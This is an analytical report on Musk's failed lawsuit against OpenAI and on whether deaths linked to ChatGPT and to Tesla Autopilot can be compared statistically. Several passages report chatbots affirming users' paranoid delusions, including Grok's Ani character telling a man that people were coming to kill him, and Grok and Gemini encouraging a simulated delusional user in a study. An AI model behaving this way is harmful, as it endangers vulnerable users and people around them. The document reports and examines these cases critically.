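He changed this on 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) said he would seek nothing for himself and wanted all the money to go to the OpenAI charity. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, make them give up their financial gains and reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

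OpenAI objected that this was a different case from the one it had prepared for. At a hearing on 13 March, the judge had asked Musk's lawyer whether the remedy was the same for all the claims, and he had said it was. OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, because the judge had already dismissed his claims of that type. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said helping the charity had been the essence of the complaint from the start. The January filing makes that hard to believe, although it did mention a possible injunction.

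The new demand was at least easier to defend in public. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk’s “amended” notice of remedies* (2026) pointed out that jurors would probably know Musk was the richest man in the world. Reports of the verdict in May still described the nonprofit as the intended recipient of the money, by then about $150 billion. But Musk gave up his personal claim eleven weeks after the exchange with Altman, so giving it up doesn't show that he had no financial interest when he posted.

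The April filing was also closer to the subject of the exchange than any earlier filing. Musk asked for a permanent order requiring "safety-first AI development" and wanted the court to keep authority over any future product release that affected this commitment. If the judge had granted it, she might have had to decide whether a new version of ChatGPT was safe enough to release. OpenAI called this unworkable, and a court would have struggled to do it without a definition of "safety-first".

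### How much of the safety argument reached the jury

Musk had raised the deaths in the case months before he posted about them, when he claimed in his September 2025 deposition that ChatGPT, unlike Grok, had led to suicides. The Raines had sued OpenAI a few weeks before the deposition. The lawyers also asked him about a March 2023 open letter, which he and more than 1,100 others had signed, calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He said he had signed because it "seemed like a good idea", according to The Hans India.

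The deposition did not become public until late February 2026. Whether or not the comparison with Grok proves anything, the testimony shows that Musk had made his complaint about suicides before January.

Musk then asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about the business and competitive practices of his company xAI, including evidence about Grok. In her order of 25 March, she called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue". She let OpenAI present xAI as a competitor but said she would not allow a "mini-trial" about the company and the details of its corporate documents. She also refused to exclude the testimony and exhibits that Musk had attached to his request.

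The same order limited the testimony of Musk's main safety witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell could testify that AI is powerful and carries substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. He could not give his opinion that the risks might become catastrophic, partly because his report cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Even without these limits, jurors would have learned little from him about ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, because he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices.

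Both sides were still arguing in public three months after the exchange over ChatGPT and Tesla. On 27 April, the day before opening statements, Musk made a series of jabs at OpenAI's leaders on X. The judge then asked him and his counterparts to "control your propensity to use social media to make things worse outside this courtroom", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

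On 30 April Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again to get testimony about extinction before the jury. He told the judge, "We all could die because of AI," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge found it ironic that Musk was running a company in the same field despite these risks, and said she suspected many people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She then told the parties that the trial was not about AI's safety risks.

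Gonzalez Rogers added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). The suits by families of people who died are much more likely to lead to such a trial than a donor's claim about a charity. During Musk's testimony, the judge also cut short his warnings about threats to humanity, saying of the jury, "They got it. It's enough" (SFist, 2026).

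### What the two men said about safety under oath

Musk testified that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether being for-profit made an AI company less safe. Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI had that risk too, and Musk said yes.

That was a candid answer, but it weakened his attack on OpenAI. If the profit motive makes ChatGPT dangerous, it should make Grok dangerous too. Musk replied that he didn't object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. This is a coherent complaint about how OpenAI treated its donors, but it doesn't explain why a parent should worry more about ChatGPT than about a chatbot from a company that sought profits from the beginning.

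Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. When Savitt mentioned OpenAI's "safety card", Musk asked, "Why would it be a card?" According to Axios, this is an informal name for a system card, the document in which a company describes a model's limits and safety tests. Musk may have been mocking the term, since xAI publishes similar documents under another name. Savitt had invited him to identify something OpenAI was doing wrong, but he gave jurors a general theory about profit. He could have cited OpenAI's system cards, which include failure rates for conversations about self-harm.

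Altman testified on 12 May that OpenAI had needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he also accused Musk of wanting control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Training large models is very expensive, so Altman's argument about money has some force as a reason for seeking investors, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI spent enough of their money on protecting users.

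Musk's lawyers focused on Altman's honesty. They cited critical testimony from former OpenAI leaders, including Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, and raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This evidence is a reason to check Altman's assurances about ChatGPT, but none of it concerned the deaths.

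Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI, but he said under oath that his contribution was $38 million "in strict monetary terms."

### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its finding, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

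The deadline depended mainly on what Musk knew and when. He filed the suit in 2024, so it could fail if he had known about the events behind it before 2021. OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk had told the court that he didn't conclude OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture until 2023, and that he hired lawyers to investigate then. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough long before that.

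The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise or broken one, or whether its leaders had enriched themselves unfairly. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI behaved well, and it has no bearing on how safe ChatGPT is.

Both sides immediately claimed more than the jury had found. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but nobody had asked the jurors about Musk's motive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", but the jury had not found that either.

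Musk was right that he had lost on timing, which he called a "calendar technicality". He was less fair to the judge when he wrote that she had given people a licence to loot charities if they could "keep the looting quiet for a few years". The jury's finding implies that OpenAI's conduct was not hidden from Musk.

### Whether Musk has appealed

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In mid-July, Quiroz-Gutierrez still wrote only that Musk had said he planned to appeal. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of an appeal being filed or decided.

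Musk may still have time to appeal, or he could have filed a notice of appeal that attracted little attention. The losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days from the final judgment to file, but unresolved motions or claims can delay the start of that period. OpenAI had countersued Musk in 2025, so the period may have started late if those claims were unresolved.

An appeal would be difficult. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said the deadline depended on a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge applied the wrong legal rule about when the three years began. Even then, he would probably win another hearing of his claims, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

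### Why Musk posted the warning

The main evidence that the lawsuit motivated Musk is the timing. He had just won the right to a trial, had asked for an enormous sum and was looking forward to court. Jurors might also have been less sympathetic to OpenAI if the public associated ChatGPT with deaths. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that for Musk "the lawsuit itself was the whole point", whether or not he won. If so, damaging OpenAI's reputation would have served the same purpose as the lawsuit.

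The timing of Musk's posts fits a plan to influence the trial only slightly better than it fits a coincidence. Musk attacked OpenAI often, so one of his attacks was likely to fall close to some event in the case. The January posts also had more immediate prompts in a news report about the murder-suicide and DogeDesigner's count of deaths. Neither post argued that OpenAI should have remained a nonprofit, which Musk would have needed jurors to believe.

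Other disputes also point to a rivalry between Musk and OpenAI. In February 2025, Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which OpenAI rejected. Musk's company xAI was also suing OpenAI. In one case, xAI accused OpenAI of trying to thwart competition, and OpenAI responded by accusing xAI of destroying evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). In another, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

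A judge permanently dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees. Several lawsuits against the same competitor suggest a broad campaign, though filing a weak case doesn't prove bad faith.

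The wording of Musk's warning is also consistent with rivalry. He told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT specifically, although other companies' chatbots can also pander to delusions. He did not mention Grok's sexualised images, which regulators were investigating that week.

Musk's concern about AI could still be sincere, as his criticism of OpenAI in 2020 suggests. He also helped found OpenAI partly because he thought Google was careless about the danger. But these earlier concerns were mostly about AI escaping human control or one company dominating it. His interest in chatbot users' mental health appears much later, in the deposition, when he was already suing OpenAI and competing with it.

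Musk's conduct since 2023 also makes his concern look selective. Within weeks of signing the letter that called for a pause, he was planning his own chatbot. He might answer that a careful competitor was the best protection against careless ones, which is close to the original reason for founding OpenAI. That argument would be more convincing if xAI had been more careful with Grok. Savitt suggested in court that Musk worried more whenever someone else was in charge, and that fits most of the record.

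Rivalry therefore best explains the warning, including its timing, its target and what Musk left out. He may also have been genuinely horrified by the murder-suicide, since people often believe accusations that suit them. The evidence that he was deliberately trying to influence the lawsuit is weaker.

Altman had interests of his own. He was a defendant in Musk's suit, his company faced several wrongful-death suits, and he needed the public to trust ChatGPT. His remarks about Tesla and Grok anticipated OpenAI's trial strategy of presenting Musk as a hypocrite about safety. But he did not mention the lawsuit in his reply, and he had a simpler reason to answer Musk, who had just warned a very large audience against ChatGPT. His conciliatory words about the deaths could have been sincere as well as legally prudent.

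Musk and Altman began quarrelling over investors in July 2026, after Apple sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets. Musk called Altman "Scam Altman", and Altman mocked Musk's plans for data centres in space. SpaceX had gone public the month before, and OpenAI had confidentially filed to do the same. Musk also repeated his accusation that Altman had stolen a charity, which a jury had declined to consider two months earlier.

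## Can deaths linked to ChatGPT be compared with deaths linked to Autopilot?

Nobody can make a fair comparison with the figures now public. The counts of nine deaths linked to ChatGPT and "more than 50" linked to Autopilot follow different rules and cover different periods. Neither accounts for how much people use the product or for deaths it may have prevented.

Altman and Musk each cited a death count without context against the other's product, Altman to criticize Autopilot and Musk to warn people off ChatGPT. Yet both have used context to defend their own products. Altman pointed to ChatGPT's enormous number of users, and Musk has long cited the lives Autopilot may save.

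### What each man argued

Musk argued in his post that nobody should let their loved ones use ChatGPT because nine deaths have been linked to it. This conclusion follows only if people should avoid any product linked to deaths, a premise he left unstated and hardly anyone believes. It would rule out many medicines, swimming pools and every make of car, including Tesla's.

The warning would make sense if ChatGPT's users were more likely to die than they would be without it, or with a different chatbot. Nine linked deaths can't establish that without something to compare them with. They do support the more modest advice to pay attention when a relative in crisis starts spending hours with ChatGPT, because there are chat logs in which it agreed with a dangerous delusion.

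Altman said that more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot and that Musk's companies had made bad decisions about Grok. In his closing jibe, he concluded that Musk is in no position to criticise. Logicians call this kind of reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It doesn't show that Musk's warning was wrong, just as a driver's speeding doesn't show that he is wrong about ice on the road ahead.

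Musk's record would matter more if readers on X had to take his word about the deaths, but most of the claims were in public lawsuits or news reports. Jurors at the trial did have to take his word for some things, so OpenAI's lawyer could reasonably bring up his record there too. According to Axios, the lawyer challenged Musk's image of himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation" and asked whether anyone else had ever said that Musk's meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

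Altman could have used Tesla more effectively by arguing that if Musk accepts Autopilot despite more than 50 linked deaths, nine linked deaths aren't enough on their own to condemn ChatGPT. This would have shown that Musk's argument was missing a premise. But Altman wrote in the same post that Autopilot was unsafe to release, so he could hardly present it as acceptable despite the deaths.

### What a fair comparison needs

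The deaths can be compared only if "linked" means the same thing for both products. The broad Autopilot counts include a death if the system was on around the time of the crash, or if someone said it was. The ChatGPT count includes a death only if someone has complained about the chatbot's part in it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it describes an association without asserting a cause. Most of the counted Autopilot deaths are associated with Autopilot in the same sense. An equivalent ChatGPT count would include anyone who died shortly after using it, whatever they had used it for.

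A comparison also has to account for how much people used each product. Miles work well as a measure for cars, but chatbots have no obvious unit, since a thousand requests for recipes carry less risk than one long night of talking about death. Messages also can't be sensibly converted into miles, so the two products can't share a single death rate. The best anyone could do is estimate how much each product raises or lowers deaths compared with what would have happened without it, and then compare the two effects.

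That requires a base rate, meaning how often people die this way regardless of the products they use. It also requires an estimate of what would have happened to these particular people without the product. The two can differ considerably, because people who confide in a chatbot about suicide are already at much higher risk than the average user.

Without Autopilot, the same driver would usually drive the same trip manually, whereas someone without ChatGPT might turn to a friend, a search engine, another chatbot or nobody at all.

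### How the deaths come to light

Tesla's cars record crash data, and the company must report fatal crashes involving driver assistance. Some cases are missed, but reporting doesn't depend on a victim's family coming forward.

OpenAI has no comparable system for deaths among its users. It would often have no way of knowing that a user had died, because an unused account looks the same if the user has switched to another chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg's death is counted among those linked to ChatGPT only because her parents looked for and found her conversations, five months after she died.

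A lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot may come months after the death, as happened with Google's Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025, and his father sued in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* described the case as apparently the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. When Musk and Altman argued in January, Google seems to have faced no wrongful-death suit over Gemini, although Gavalas had died more than three months earlier.

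People who survive a crisis can report it themselves. One support group has collected 414 cases of harm from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. But survivors have to recognise what happened and find the group before they can report to it.

Crash reporting counts some deaths that had nothing to do with the software, such as those where another driver was at fault. Relying on relatives to report deaths linked to ChatGPT misses an unknown number of them. Parents who discover months of intimate conversations after a suicide may also, understandably, blame ChatGPT for a death it didn't cause.

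### The numbers for ChatGPT

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a notice from an international suicide-prevention association. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at a rate of about 9 per 100,000, the expected number would be

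800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year

This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population, and suicide rates vary widely by age, sex and country. If the users' rate were half or double the world's, the total would be 36,000 or 144,000. At either rate, tens of thousands of users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them.

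If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. The nine known cases are compatible with either. ChatGPT could contribute to 100 deaths a year and prevent 820, and the public would still hear about a handful of the 100 and almost none of the 820. Or it could contribute to 720 deaths and prevent none, in which case only about one in 80 would have become public.

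National or global statistics wouldn't settle the question either. The WHO's adjusted suicide rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9 between 2019 and 2021, a change of about 1%, before ChatGPT existed. If a chatbot had an effect of that size, it couldn't be distinguished from the effects of everything else that changes suicide rates.

If a court or a careful reading of the logs established that ChatGPT contributed to a death in even one of the nine cases, that would prove it can happen, but it wouldn't show how often it does.

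In September 2025, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people who use ChatGPT die by suicide each week. That comes to 78,000 a year, slightly more than the 72,000 above, because he assumed 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, while the WHO's total implies closer to 14,000.

In The Singju Post's transcript of his interview with Tucker Carlson, Altman hedged the figure with "assuming this is right". He then said of these people, "They probably talked about it", but gave no evidence for this.

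Altman also described the deaths only as missed chances to help, telling Carlson, "Maybe we could have said something better". The families say ChatGPT made things worse, and an estimate that assumes it had no effect can't be used to test that claim.

Altman said in the same interview that he hears all day about lives ChatGPT has saved. As with the nine deaths, people volunteer these stories, nobody has counted them systematically, and it is hard to know what would have happened without ChatGPT.

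Altman was more persuasive about scale. He said he loses the most sleep over "very small decisions" about how the model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it. With that many users, a change in tone that no tester would notice could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths a year.

### The numbers for Autopilot

Tesla's driver assistance had covered more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) worldwide by November 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里。* (2026). In 2024, InsideEVs reported an American road death rate of 1.33 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 17 billion miles of ordinary driving would produce about 227 deaths. The largest count of deaths linked to Autopilot is 65, which is 71% lower.

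The two figures are a poor match, so they are weaker evidence for Musk than they appear. The death count ends in October 2025, 13 months before the mileage does, and the mileage may not include Autopilot. Drivers had covered 8.2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving alone by February 2026, and Drive Tesla Canada reported that they were adding more than 20 million a day, nearly 30% more than a few months earlier. At a constant pace they would have reached about 13 billion by November, and with continued growth they could have reached 17 billion. If Full Self-Driving accounts for all of those miles, more than half of them came after the death count ended, and most of the deaths involved a different system.

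The American average is also a poor base rate, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways and in fairly new cars. If the right rate for such driving were half the average, the expected number of deaths would fall to about 114. The apparent advantage would then disappear if the count of 65 had missed 49 deaths. Electrek has found nine fatal crashes that the press covered without mentioning driver assistance. On the other hand, if the mileage leaves out Autopilot, the true distance is much greater and the death rate lower. Outsiders can't tell which of these errors is larger.

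Tesla has published a better comparison for its newer system, Full Self-Driving. *Article 39*, a web page supporting the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, compares the system with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It reports a 40% to 69% lower rate of major collisions with Full Self-Driving, based on nearly 2 billion miles from 2025.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes much of the difference between cars, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on and can take over when the road gets difficult. The result also covers collisions, not deaths, and provides little evidence about the older Autopilot that Altman criticised.

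The table puts the rough figures side by side, mainly to show how badly they fit.

| | ChatGPT | Tesla's driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Linked deaths | 9, to November 2025 | 65, to October 2025 |
| Exposure | 800 million people a week | 17 billion miles, to November 2026 |
| Deaths expected at average rates | 72,000 suicides a year | 227 road deaths |
| Linked deaths as a share of those expected | 0.01% | 29% |

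Almost all of the more than 2,000-fold gap in the last row comes from the counting rules, so it doesn't prove that Tesla's software is that much worse than ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's deaths included everyone who had used it shortly before dying, as the Autopilot counts roughly do, nearly all of the 72,000 would qualify. ChatGPT's share would then be close to 100%, and it would look worse than Autopilot.

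### Whether Grok's record supports Musk

In his September 2025 deposition, Musk treated the absence of known suicides linked to Grok as a sign that it was safer than ChatGPT. This inference would be reasonable if Grok had as many users as ChatGPT.

Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, with an estimated 83.5 million a month at the end of 2025, about a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly figure. PolitiFact reporter Tuquero (2025) put ChatGPT's share of all traffic to generative AI services at about 71%, which leaves about 29% for Grok and all other competitors.

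When Musk testified, relatives and reporters had publicly linked five deaths to ChatGPT. If deaths become known in proportion to use, the chance that Grok would have none is roughly

P(none) = e^(−5 × 0.104 × r)

where 0.104 is Grok's number of users divided by ChatGPT's and r is how dangerous Grok is per user compared with ChatGPT.

| If Grok were | Chance of no known deaths |
|---|---|
| As dangerous as ChatGPT | 59% |
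| Twice as dangerous | 35% |
| Six times as dangerous | 4% |

So a clean record for Grok was the most likely outcome even if it was exactly as dangerous as ChatGPT, and unsurprising if it was twice as dangerous. The calculation favors Musk because it compares Grok's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users. It also doesn't account for the possibility that reporters and lawyers looked harder for cases involving ChatGPT. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* noted that nearly all of a handful of reported delusion cases involved ChatGPT, which it called the most widely used chatbot.

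The fact that no deaths have been linked to Grok counts slightly in its favour, because deaths have been linked to much smaller services than ChatGPT, including Character.AI and an app called Chai. But tests of chatbots' behaviour are better evidence, and most of them count against Grok. In one study by researchers in New York and London, Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

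There has also been at least one near miss involving Grok. Adam Hourican, a father of about 50 in Northern Ireland with no history of psychosis, spent weeks talking to Ani, an animated character in Grok. Futurism, citing the BBC, reports that the chatbot told him xAI had hired a company to watch him and that people were coming to kill him. He armed himself with a hammer. Asia Business Daily adds that he also carried a knife and went outside at three in the morning. If he had met a stranger on the street, Musk's claim about Grok might no longer have been true. A count of deaths leaves out this incident, although the chatbot's behaviour closely resembled what the lawsuits allege about ChatGPT's behaviour towards Stein-Erik Soelberg.

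### What data would allow a real comparison

Tesla almost certainly has the missing data. It would need to publish deaths and miles driven with each system on and off, separated by road type, car model and software version, and to count every crash in which the system had been on within the previous 30 seconds. InsideEVs wrote that Tesla had never released a detailed safety report on either system, only one statistic each quarter. The letter from Senator Markey's office cites a May 2026 Reuters investigation into why the people who train Tesla's AI don't trust the company's safety statistics. Independent researchers with the raw data could probably resolve much of the argument within months.

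ChatGPT's effect on deaths is harder to measure than Autopilot's. Someone would have to match accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems, and then find a suitable comparison group. People who talk to ChatGPT about suicide differ too much from people who don't to be compared with them directly.

The best opportunity is OpenAI's own testing. Companies often give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, so OpenAI could compare deaths among people who happened to receive different versions, provided it had good reason to think both were safe. Even then, the numbers would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two equal groups, a study needs about

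deaths in each group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

where d is the relative difference in the death rate. For a 10% difference this gives 1,568 deaths, or about 17 million users in each group for a year. OpenAI could manage that. For a 1% difference it gives 156,800 deaths, which would take about 1.7 billion users in each group, more than four times as many people altogether as used ChatGPT in a week.

Even a perfect one-year trial therefore couldn't detect the 720 deaths in the earlier example. Unless the effect is large, neither Altman nor Musk can show whether ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes.

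Studies of more common outcomes, such as suicide attempts and emergency hospital visits, would need far fewer people. Coroners could also start asking whether someone had been confiding in a chatbot, much as crash investigators check whether driver assistance was on. The answers wouldn't establish a cause, but they would give a more complete count than relying on families to come forward. Researchers also need real conversations between users and chatbots. Moore and colleagues found none in the earlier tests of delusional behaviour they reviewed.

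### What no death rate captures

Some of the dead never used the product or chose to be exposed to it. Suzanne Adams's son discussed her with ChatGPT, and her estate's suit alleges that OpenAI sold a defective product that "validated a user’s paranoid delusions about his own mother", as Fortune (2025) reported. Naibel Benavides was a bystander near a car on Autopilot. Many people think a company owes more to a bystander than to a customer who has accepted a risk, and a death rate that counts the two together hides that distinction.

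Danger to bystanders is a larger part of the problem with cars than with chatbots, since every trip on a public road exposes strangers to some risk. A chatbot usually affects the person typing. When it endangers someone else, that person may be a relative who doesn't know what the conversations contain.

Consent is complicated even for users. Tesla tells drivers that they must supervise Autopilot, and an adult can understand that warning and still ignore it. Someone who has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious, or that their family is plotting against them, cannot easily judge the risk of continuing to use it. Altman told Carlson that he generally likes to treat adult users like adults, but that OpenAI should perhaps take away some freedom from people in "fragile mental places".

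Teenagers who are too young to drive a Tesla can still use ChatGPT. Musk's advice is easier for a parent to defend than his evidence for it, because a parent doesn't need proof that a product is dangerous before keeping it from a 13-year-old, and most teenagers would lose little by doing without it. The same caution would apply to Grok, though, and keeping a lonely teenager off a chatbot could backfire if it's the only thing they will talk to.

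Altman accepted in the interview that minors are a special case. He said it would be "very reasonable" for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company can't reach the parents, but he stressed that this was not yet its final position.

The hardest question is whether a product's benefits can justify the deaths it contributes to. If ChatGPT contributed to 100 deaths and prevented 820, keeping it would save lives overall. The families of the 100 could still say that OpenAI had wronged them, particularly if it could have prevented those deaths without losing the benefits. The same objection applies to Musk's defence of Autopilot, since Tesla could have monitored drivers more strictly from the start and kept whatever safety the system provides.

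Altman told Carlson that if he made kitchen knives, he would understand that they would kill some number of people each year. The comparison is fair as a reason to accept some deaths from a useful product. But unlike a knife, ChatGPT can encourage its user, and OpenAI can update it for everyone at once, while a knife maker can't change knives already sold.
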